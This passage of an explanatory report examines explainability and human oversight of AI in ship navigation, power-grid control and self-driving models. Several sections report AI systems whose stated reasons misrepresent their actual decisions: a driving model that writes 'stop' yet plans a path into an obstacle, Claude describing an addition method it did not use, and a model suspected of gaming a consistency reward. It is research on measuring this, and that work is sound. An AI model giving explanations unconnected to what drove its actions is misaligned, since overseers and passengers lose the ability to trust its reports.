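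The regulations already require ships, where circumstances allow, to make course changes large enough for others to notice easily. *Autonomous ships and the COLREGS* (2019) argues that an autonomous vessel should behave like any other ship. The officer on the ferry could then interpret its movements without knowing anything about its software.

Designers can build some predictability into the system. The system that Jose and colleagues used recalculates its plan every five seconds, so it could in principle keep changing the ship's movements. To discourage this, it penalizes departures from the previous course and speed. A higher penalty should produce steadier movements that are easier for other ships to predict, but may also make the system slower to respond when another ship does something unexpected.

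Timing also affects how people judge a manoeuvre. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance scenarios*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people with varying maritime experience to observe an autonomous ship as another vessel approached from its right. Their trust in the ship grew during routine sailing, fell sharply while it chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. They trusted it more when it followed the regulations and acted at a suitable time, and less when it acted very early or at the last moment.

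Observers may not connect an early turn with the approaching ship, even though turning early seems safe. The study concerned trust in a supervised ship, so it is only indirect evidence about the officer on the ferry. A better test would put navigators on the other ship's bridge and ask them to predict what the autonomous ship will do next.

### What the international code asks for

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains that the code is voluntary, applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

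The code appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It defines situation awareness using the same three levels as Endsley. Under the code, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and take control. They should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. The navigation system should also make its information and analysis accessible "as necessary", which would allow a layered display.

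The rules on alerts fit the experiments' findings about time. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do, with the cause available on request. Where practicable, a situation should produce only one alert.

The IMO does not specify how long "ample time" is, and a single number is unlikely to suit both a slow cargo ship and a fast boat. But the code says that remote operators should help validate systems in realistic scenarios before certification. Companies could use those tests to measure how long operators take to understand each display and how often they notice that a fishing boat is missing from it.

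Under a separate clause, software should be transparent and explainable for all its decision-making processes. IMO describes the aim as giving relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. This mostly calls for a global explanation of the system, and the clause includes no test of whether an explanation of why a ship made a particular turn is faithful.

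The ship's logs should be detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions. Companies should keep them for at least 30 days, much less than the six months in the EU AI Act. Data stored on board should also be protected during an incident and retrievable afterwards. That should help after a collision, but the records of a near miss might be gone if someone complains two months later. National maritime authorities and accident investigators can request the logs, but the code gives the ferry's crew and owner no such right.

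IMO defines third parties more narrowly than this report does, as people who engage with the ship without operating it, such as pilots, port staff and people in distress. The crew of a passing ship might count if they radioed the ship. The control centre should be able to communicate with third parties, but the code does not entitle them to an explanation.

IMO is much clearer about responsibility. It says every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, even when ashore with the software steering. It also says crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over, which is hard for people watching a system that nearly always works. Vasquez could have looked through the windscreen, but a master ashore may have no view of the sea except through the ship's own sensors, and would still be responsible if those sensors missed the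 fishing boat.

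## Readable rules for an AI that switches power lines

The collision-avoidance system that Jose and colleagues tested could explain a turn using the same costs that had determined it. A trained neural network has no such list of costs to read. To get around this, researchers working on electricity grids have tried training a network to control the grid, copying its behaviour into a decision tree small enough to read, and using the tree to control the grid instead.

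### Relieving an overloaded line

Transmission lines carry electricity at high voltage from power stations to the substations that feed towns and factories. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), explains that a line loaded beyond its thermal limit heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground, so protective equipment or an operator disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of disconnections can end in a blackout.

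Operators can't send power down a line of their choice, because electricity divides among all available paths. They can pay some power stations to produce less and others to produce more, which is called redispatch. They can also change the grid's connections, which costs almost nothing, by switching a line off or back on or by splitting a substation. In a substation, lines, generators and consumers connect to metal conductors called busbars. If they all share one busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. Moving some of them to another busbar splits it into two.

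Suppose lines A and B bring 70 and 90 megawatts into a substation, and lines C and D carry the power away. With a single busbar, C carries 110 megawatts, which is over its limit of 100, and D carries 50. The operator can fix this by connecting A and D to one busbar and B and C to another, so that C carries only the 90 megawatts from B and D carries the 70 from A. In a real grid, the flows on A and B would change too, so the operator has to check the result before switching. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues write in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that grid engineers still search for such solutions by hand, using their experience and testing each idea in a simulator.

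### Training the network and copying it

Reinforcement learning automates the search by trial and error. At each step, the controller receives the state of the grid, such as the load on every line and the busbar each element is connected to. It takes an action, such as splitting a substation, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

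V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the current state, r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and a step every five minutes, a reward an hour away counts for 89% of an immediate one, and a reward a day away counts for 6%.

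In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used this discount factor to train a controller on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions. They rewarded the controller for keeping the grid running longer and leaving spare capacity on the lines, and penalised it for overloads, forbidden actions and blackouts. They trained a fairly small neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy changes at once. Training lasted 200,000 steps and skipped calm periods, when there was little to decide.

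They then ran the trained network and recorded what it did whenever at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each of these stressed states, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear in the records with different actions.

Finally, Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted a decision tree to the records. The fitting algorithm looks for the question about a single input, such as whether a certain element is on busbar 1, that best separates the recorded actions. It divides the records by the answer and repeats the process within each group. They stopped it at 100 leaves, the end points that each specify an action. Copying a policy into a simpler model like this is called policy distillation. They also fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees.

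The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states, and one of the network's top three in 99.9%. These scores are less impressive than they would be if the network had used all 219 actions equally, because it mostly used two, which rearranged substations 8 and 3. The tree therefore mostly had to learn when to use each of those two.

The more important test was whether the tree could run the grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran each controller on 100 new episodes, which lasted three simulated weeks unless the grid failed first.

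| Controller | Episodes that lasted one week | Episodes completed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 26 | 3 | 5.5 days |
| Neural network | 72 | 37 | 13.5 days |
| Decision tree | 85 | 59 | 16.4 days |
| Random forest | 85 | 59 | 16.4 days |

The tree did better than the network it was copied from. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is because the network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, so it sometimes took an inferior action when several looked about equally good. The tree always gives the same answer in the same state, which removes that source of error. It also learned only from stressed states, where the choice matters most. They don't report how the network would have done with the randomness switched off, so it is unclear how much of the gap the randomness explains.

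### Explaining the network or replacing it

One way a company could use this tree is to leave the network in charge of the grid and show operators the tree's reasoning as a post-hoc explanation. In about 22% of stressed states, the tree's action would then differ from the network's first choice. The 99.9% figure doesn't solve this problem, because a reason for the network's second choice doesn't explain its first.

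The other 78 cases may be more misleading than those 22, where the operator could at least see that something was wrong. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. The tree could therefore reach the right action for a reason that had little to do with the network's choice. The tree that explained flight delays in the TAPAS air traffic trial may have had the same problem.

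The company could instead remove the network and let the tree control the grid. The questions on the path to a leaf then produce the action, so they explain it faithfully even when the network would have chosen differently. If engineers add a safety filter that can block the tree's choice, the explanation also has to include the filter.

A faithful explanation can still leave out what an operator needs. She might read that the controller rearranged substation 8 because element 8 was on busbar 1 (elements and substations are numbered separately). That is the real cause, but she would need a simulation of the power flows to learn which line was close to its limit and whether the switch will relieve it. The tree contains the rule because the network often did the same thing in similar states, and the evidence that the rule works comes from the 100 test episodes.

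### The case for using only readable models

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for replacing black boxes in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, a 2019 article that Dmitruka and Freivalds cite. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a complete copy, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong about some cases, and users may not know which ones. Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities instead of raw pixels. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

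McDermid and colleagues reply that simple models are often less powerful. The grid experiment favours Rudin, since the readable controller did better than the opaque one, but the opaque one was not very good. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested several controllers on a 14-substation grid. An ordinary PPO controller kept the grid running for 40% of the available time, and a heavily refined one for 92%. The best controller, which reached 98%, was based on AlphaZero, a program first built for board games. It simulated sequences of actions before choosing one.

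The tree survived 78% of the time in its own test. The test that Zetto and colleagues used isn't directly comparable and seems to have been harder, because a controller that did nothing lasted about three days in it, compared with five and a half in the tree's test. If so, the tree may be further behind the best controllers than the percentages suggest. The tree outperformed its teacher, but that doesn't show that a grid company would lose nothing by insisting on a readable model.

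A controller can also avoid learned policies altogether. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a 2026 competition on a larger grid, with 118 substations. It generates promising actions, simulates the next 10 minutes for each, and scores them with a written formula that covers overloads, wasted renewable energy and the cost of redispatch. It completed 189 of the 208 final test scenarios. Engineers could explain its choices by comparing the actions' scores, as Jose and colleagues did for the ship.

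This controller also shows why readable rules are useful. The competition simulated attacks that disconnected lines, but no attack could start in a region where one of the lines open to attack was already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one such line per region switched off when the grid had capacity to spare. This tactic helps in the competition but would be pointless in a storm. They wrote the rule by hand and describe it openly, so anyone adapting the controller for a real grid would know to remove it. If a neural network had learned the same tactic, engineers might have seen only that it tended to leave certain lines disconnected.

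### Measuring which inputs matter

Dmitruka and Freivalds used permutation importance to compare the inputs that the network and the tree relied on. This post-hoc method shuffles one input's values among the recorded states, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much worse the model does. Suppose a controller picks the right action in 90 of 100 states, but in only 70 after testers shuffle the load on line 11. That input has an importance of 20 points. If shuffling the date changes nothing, the controller probably isn't using the date.

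The result is an average over many states, so it can't explain why the controller acted at 6:05 this evening. It can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose lines 11 and 12 run side by side and always carry the same load, and the controller uses both. When testers shuffle either line alone, the other still supplies the information, and the score falls only to 88. Each line appears to contribute only 2 points, although shuffling both might lower the score by 20. Shuffling also creates states that could never occur, such as one parallel line near its limit while the other is almost empty, and testers learn little about the controller's behavior in real states from how it responds to these.

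This is a serious weakness on a power grid, where nearly all the inputs are physically linked. The most important single input was the load on line 11 for the network and the busbar of element 8 for the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured the importance of whole groups of inputs, such as all the line loads. That can help with parallel lines, but moving an element to another busbar also changes the loads, so the groups are still correlated with each other.

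The evidence about the tree is better, because anyone can read its questions. The first is about the busbar of element 8, and 14 of the 20 inputs that contribute most to the tree's splits describe busbar connections. The only evidence about the network is the permutation test, so the finding that it relied mainly on line loads is plausible but much less certain.

### How far the tree can be trusted

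The tree is readable compared with the random forest, which has 190,628 nodes and did no better at running the grid. A complete account of the forest's workings would also be faithful, since they determine its actions, but no operator could read it. Even with the single tree, reaching an action may take 18 questions. An engineer could review all 100 rules in a day or two, but an operator with a few minutes would probably want only the last few questions, or a short summary that somebody had checked against the full path.

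Readable rules can still be unsafe. In one episode, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode counted as a success. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate controller, not a safety-certified system. They would add action filters, checks on what happens if a line fails, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions. They also warn that rules based on busbar connections may work badly when the same connections occur with different electrical loads.

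Grid size is a bigger obstacle. In a 2021 competition on about a third of the 118-substation grid, controllers had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from, compared with 219 here. A tree that covered even a small share of them might need thousands of leaves. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which tested an optimiser on data from two European grids, reports that results on the same grid vary vastly by time of day. If that is typical, two frequently used actions will handle few of the situations that arise on a national grid.

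Optimisers already work at that scale, though more slowly. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tests one on 71 past days of German grid data. It reduced simulated redispatch by about 7%, with a median of 34 minutes of computing time for each hour planned. That is fast enough to plan the next day but too slow when a line will disconnect in 15 minutes. Its developers also want a person to check the plans, because the model leaves out some constraints that operators face.

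### Warning the operator before a failure

An operator supervising a controller may find a warning that the controller is about to run out of good options more useful than the reason behind each switch. In 2019, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, started a series of competitions for grid controllers. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which controllers earned part of their score by raising an alarm before they failed.

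An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. The organisers reasoned that a later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem. The controller also had to name which of three regions the trouble would start in, and it lost a third of the points for a wrong answer. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each controller an attention budget. Every alarm used one point of the budget, which recovered by 1.5 points a day and could never exceed three.

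The two best controllers each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. In the winner's other three failures, its best alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count. These failures often followed a sudden attack on a high-voltage line, which no controller could have predicted.

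The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 alarms for eight failures over the time it kept the grids running. Some of the other alarms probably marked real difficulties that the controller then solved, but an operator would have had to investigate them all. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither controller was trustworthy enough yet, partly because both were poor at identifying the time and place of the failure.

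The winner's alarms do have one strength as explanations, because they reported what had happened in the controller's search. The controller looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm if it found none. The runner-up relied more on general signs of trouble, such as an overload or a disconnected line, and used up its budget faster.

It may be harder to design reliable alarms for better controllers. Marot and colleagues gave the same simple alarm rule to a controller that did nothing and to one that searched for solutions. Neither completed any of the 24 scenarios. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 scenarios for the passive controller but only 10 for the active one, because the rule kept sounding alarms about problems that the active controller then fixed. When they improved the rule by simulating the loss of each vulnerable line, successful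 warnings rose to 21 for the passive controller and 13 for the active one.

No human operator took part in the competition. The attention budget was a guess at how much interruption a person would tolerate, and nobody tested whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented the blackout.

### What real operators have said

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is meant to fill this gap for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of the German one. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report on the project's work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. It includes protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, but no results from operators.

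The project's best published evidence comes from a tool that TenneT already uses. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues studied GridOptions, which forecasts overloads up to 24 hours ahead and suggests several ways to prevent them. It uses optimisation instead of a learned policy, and it presents evidence for and against each option so that operators can compare them. People make all the decisions and do the switching.

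All eight senior operators who used the tool took part. They completed the researchers' set tasks, most without help, and their average trust score on a questionnaire was 69 out of 100. Like the air traffic controllers, they disagreed about how much transparency they needed. Workload was as low as the scale allowed, but only three operators rated it, and the researchers had picked two of them because they were already good with the tool. Viebahn and colleagues also point out that they never tested what happens when the tool gives poor advice, so the study can't show whether the tool's evidence helps operators catch mistakes.

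The time available seems to matter a great deal. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, operators have time to compare several plans, but the forecasts are uncertain. During an overload, they know the problem but need a single plan quickly. Mussi and colleagues, who include many of the AI4REALNET partners, describe a "Last Time To Decide" for each action. If a line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a switch takes five minutes to carry out, the operator has 10 minutes to take in any explanation and decide.

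Operators can also explain their objections to the people who build the tools. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed configurations to experts at European grid companies and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for the software, such as keeping the number of switching actions low and coordinating with neighbouring grids. This seems a good use of operators' time, because explaining an objection once can prevent the software from repeating a bad suggestion.

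### Explaining a blackout to the people who lost power

Suppose the tree rearranges substation 8 on a winter evening, another line disconnects 20 minutes later, and a town loses power. Its residents would probably complain to their local electricity company, which doesn't run the controller. Van der Sar and colleagues note that a transmission operator's responsibility generally ends at the transformer that lowers the voltage for local distribution, so the people who could read the tree and its logs have no direct dealings with the residents. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation also excludes safety components in the electricity supply.

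Bessa, AI4REALNET's coordinator, writes in *AINETUS*, a presentation on the project's software, that "humans remain accountable". That leaves open who should speak to the town. The roles are clearer in building management. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) write that facility managers have to explain AI failures to tenants and regulators, and they recommend plain-language summaries for occupants. But tenants know who their facility manager is, and few people could name the company that runs their transmission grid. The transmission company seems the right one to prepare the explanation because it chose the controller and holds the records. The local company could then pass the explanation on.

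Residents would probably ask why the blackout hit their town and not another, and the tree may not explain that. In the simulator that Marot and colleagues describe, an episode ends as soon as any substation loses part of its supply, so a controller trained there learns to avoid every blackout and never has to choose which town should lose power. If a grid company wants to protect certain places, such as a hospital district, people have to write that priority down and can then be asked to defend it.

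Residents might also ask whether the switch caused the blackout. The company could give a useful counterfactual by simulating the same evening without the switch. The answer can vary widely, as the episodes that Dmitruka and Freivalds examined show. In one, the grid failed at about the same time whether the tree, the forest, the network or nobody was switching, so blaming the tree would make little sense. In another, the grid also failed under the tree's control, but about two weeks later than with no switching.

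## Driving models that state their reasons

The decision tree in the grid experiment gave faithful reasons, but only an engineer could understand them. Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce reasons that any passenger could follow. They take in camera images, the car's recent movement and usually a navigation instruction. They then output a short text about the scene, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and a path, a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

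A driving model's stated reason is easier to read than the log of changing labels that investigators had after the Tempe crash, but it may be weaker evidence of why the car acted. Uber's software used those labels to drive, whereas a model may compute its path without making much use of the text it writes. Claude, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, when it had actually computed the sum another way.

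The sentence about the pedestrian implies that the reason shaped the path, so a different reason would have led to a different path. It also implies that the car would not have slowed if the pedestrian had not been there. Either claim can be true without the other. The car might slow for the pedestrian because of the images, regardless of the text. Or the model might write the same sentence at every crosswalk and slow down because of it, even when nobody is crossing.

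Standard tests check neither claim. Developers compare the model's text with a reference answer and its path with the one a human driver took. A model can score well on both even if its text and its path are unrelated.

### Changing the reason and watching the path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested both claims by intervention, which means changing one thing and seeing what else changes. They used four models whose text can reach the path in different ways:

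- AutoVLA writes out its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes for movements, so it predicts each movement from the text before it.
- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, write one sentence of cause and effect. A separate component then generates the path from the language model's internal state. The two differ only in training, because Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning.
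- ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words.

Some other models had to be left out. OmniDrive's planner, for example, does not use the written reasoning at all, and nobody could tell this from reading that reasoning.

For each scene, the researchers first let the model write its own reason and plan a path. They then edited the reason and had the model plan again, with the images and everything else unchanged. They deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it to be wrong, negated it with a template, or swapped in a decision from another scene.

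A model's path may shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. The researchers therefore also had the model plan from a paraphrase of its reason, and subtracted that shift:

effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. How far the path moved when the cameras were blanked served as the reference for judging whether an effect was large.

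Suppose a car travelling at 7 metres a second plans to stop for a pedestrian. The table gives invented figures for its planned positions, in metres ahead of where it is now.

| Reason given to the model | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: stop for the pedestrian | 6.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Paraphrase: halt to let the pedestrian cross | 6.1 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
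| Negated: the way is clear, keep going | 6.2 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 |

The paraphrase moves the path by 0.3 metres on average and the negated reason moves it by 0.9, so negating the reason adds 0.6 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, the negation has 20% of that effect. The text therefore influences the path but does not control it. The car still slows almost to a halt, whereas a car that followed the negated reason would have kept its speed and been 28 metres ahead after four seconds.

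The researchers ran the real test on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The next table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Wrong decision | Negated decision | Another scene's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
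| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended on having some text, but its meaning mattered much less. When the researchers reversed ORION's decision, its path changed no more than it did after a paraphrase. Both models were probably trained only with sensible text, so empty or meaningless text may have disrupted them simply because it was unfamiliar.

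Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of decision, while Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the path depend more on the text. But the strongest edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by only 0.64 metres on average, less than a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. These figures also don't measure whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

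An engineer might welcome these results, because a car whose cameras show a pedestrian should stop even if someone has inserted a false sentence into its reasoning. A model that normally relies on its text but overrides it when the images contradict it would also score low on this test.

The deletion results make that account less likely for Alpamayo-1.5. Removing the text moved the model's planned path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. A false reason can shift the path a little, but the model needs so little from the text that its stated reason hardly explains how it normally drives.

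### Removing the object from the images

Testing whether the pedestrian was a cause requires removing her from the scene. Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of test on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They identified the object named in each model's reason and used an image-editing tool to erase it from every frame, along with its shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path from the edited images.

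The new reasons consistently stopped mentioning the missing object. This is good evidence that the models write about what their cameras show instead of repeating stock phrases.

The planned path did not always change when the explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation was that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed nearly the same. The researchers illustrate such mismatches but do not count them, so their test shows that the object was a cause of the explanation, but not how often it was a cause of the path.

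They also ran a simpler check, with no edits, of whether a model that wrote "left" went left. AutoVLA did what it had written in 187 of the 202 DriveLM scenes where it committed to a side. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both slightly less than half.

Bends in the road may explain some of the Alpamayo mismatches, because the researchers looked at which side the path ended on. A car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. But bends should affect both groups of paths, so those labelled "left" should still end further left than those labelled "right". The typical difference between the groups was 1 centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

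AutoVLA's results show that a car's written reasons can describe its turns accurately while having little effect on its path. The car did what it had written 187 times out of 202, which would naturally lead a passenger to conclude that the reasons were steering it. But changing the decision in the text barely changed the path. The text and the path may both have followed from something else, such as a navigation instruction to turn left.

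### Cars that mention a hazard and still hit it

A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its planned path is most dangerous when the car has to stop. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) put stationary obstacles in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5. Across 144 scenes, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

The model had the information it needed. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal image data to tell scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one. Given one scene of each kind, the classifier would correctly pick the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. Yet the model planned a path that hit the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. Many of those paths included braking, but too late to avoid the collision.

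The model could also plan a safe stop. Giving the obstacle's exact position to the component that generates the path reduced collisions from 58.1% to 14.5% without retraining. The remaining collisions all occurred at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop.

The planned distance depended mostly on how fast the car had just been going. Hiding the car's recent movement from the model changed its forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping its written reason had the smallest effect. The earlier percentages therefore look even weaker, because a fifth of the cameras' effect is not much if the cameras have only modest control over how far Alpamayo-1.5 travels.

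In another test, the researchers turned a vehicle stopped 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of in line with it. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Anyone reading the text would have thought the car had become much more cautious. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so Cercola and colleagues treat this result as supporting evidence only.

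The problem persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle stopped ahead, it slowed by about 2 metres a second but still hit the vehicle in 13. When given the exact position, it hit none. Another model, Senna, chose to slow or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was a hazard, even though its text often described the stopped vehicle.

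All these hazards were artificial, so the figures don't predict how often such cars would crash. In recorded scenes, where the nearby objects were mostly vehicles parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths touched an object. But this fault is hard to find in recordings, because human drivers usually avoid situations where they must brake hard for something standing in their lane.

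In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory reasons in a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others in turn, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path every time, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's recent movement. OpenREAD responded to the reasons only when the researchers hid the images.

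This was a single scene, so it doesn't contradict the small average effect that Manalu and colleagues measured over hundreds. But it shows that the effect can be close to zero in a particular case, even when the text says to brake for a red light.

The main part of the benchmark has 7,285 questions about what matters in a scene. A green light may be the reason a car is moving, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter if she stepped out, and a parked van may not matter at all. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting paths. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9% right, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while a general-purpose model from the family it was built on got 70.6%. Chembu and colleagues marked answers as wrong if their software couldn't read them, which may account for part of the gap.

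### Rewarding consistent reasons

If developers reward a model only for accurate paths, the training does not particularly favor true reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had an annotator compare 200 responses from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

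They then trained a planner of their own to keep its reasons consistent. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then plans a path. A second model, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links:

- The description matches the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
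- The path also fits the justification.

Each of the five links scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The consistency of the whole chain is the product of these scores, so one broken link makes it zero. The planner's training reward combined Pinocchio's ratings with the accuracy of the path and the correct format.

Faithfulness, in the strict sense that Foutter and colleagues use, requires consistency. If the images led to the path only through the description, the justification and the manoeuvre, each step would have to fit the one before. A model that writes "slow down for the cyclist" but plans to accelerate is not faithful in this sense, because something other than the stated reason produced the path.

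But a stated reason can pass every consistency check without affecting how the car drives. For example, a planner could use only the car's speed and a map, while a separate program looks at the images and the finished path and writes a reason that fits both. All five links would hold, even though every reason was made up afterwards and replacing the text would not change the driving. AutoVLA's accurate but uninfluential descriptions come close to this. Since such a car's reasons contain no inconsistencies, only an intervention can show that they don't affect its driving.

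On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the new planner was fully consistent 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for its paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. The new planner's average path error was 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 metres for the planner rewarded only for its paths. The extra 0.15 metres seems a small drawback, provided the reasons have really improved.

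Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and judged the results. It is a reasonable judge, since it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link. But the planner may partly have learned what Gemini rates as consistent.

A model rewarded for agreement between its text and its path can earn the reward either by driving as it has written or by writing whatever suits the path. Chembu and colleagues suspect that something like the latter happened to Alpamayo, whose training included such a reward. They think this taught it explanations that fit typical driving and made it worse at questions about unusual situations. They base this hypothesis on three models and did not retrain any of them to test it.

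Foutter and colleagues also tested their planner on 66 scenes to which an image tool had added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way. It gave both a fitting reason and a fitting path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes, and their planner still failed to give both in more than 90% of the scenes.

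### Taking the reasons from the planner

Most of the reasons used to train driving models come from people or language models that look at a drive afterwards and guess why the driver acted. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the reasons from the software that chose the motion. They ran three rule-based planners in a simulator and recorded each planner's explicit steps as it ran, such as calculating a safe gap or rejecting a path that would cause a collision. They turned each record into a text that gives the scene, the active constraint, the candidate manoeuvres and the decision, then trained a language model to write this text and the planner's path.

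Giving reasons made the model drive more like its teachers. With three cameras, the path error at three seconds fell from 0.47 to 0.26 metres, and the share of paths that missed by more than a set threshold fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. With eight cameras, that share fell from 10.1% to 6.0%. Short reasons gave nearly all of the improvement, so a company could give passengers only the short version. All the tests were in simulation, and the model's driving did not affect the situations it faced next.

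Gao and colleagues argue that this method couples reasons to motion by construction. That is true of the rule-based planner, but the trained model learned to imitate the planner's reasons and paths, and it could have learned them as two separate skills. The lower error shows that the reasons were useful in training, but not that the finished model uses them to choose its path. Gao and colleagues did not test this by editing the model's reasons and checking whether its path changed.

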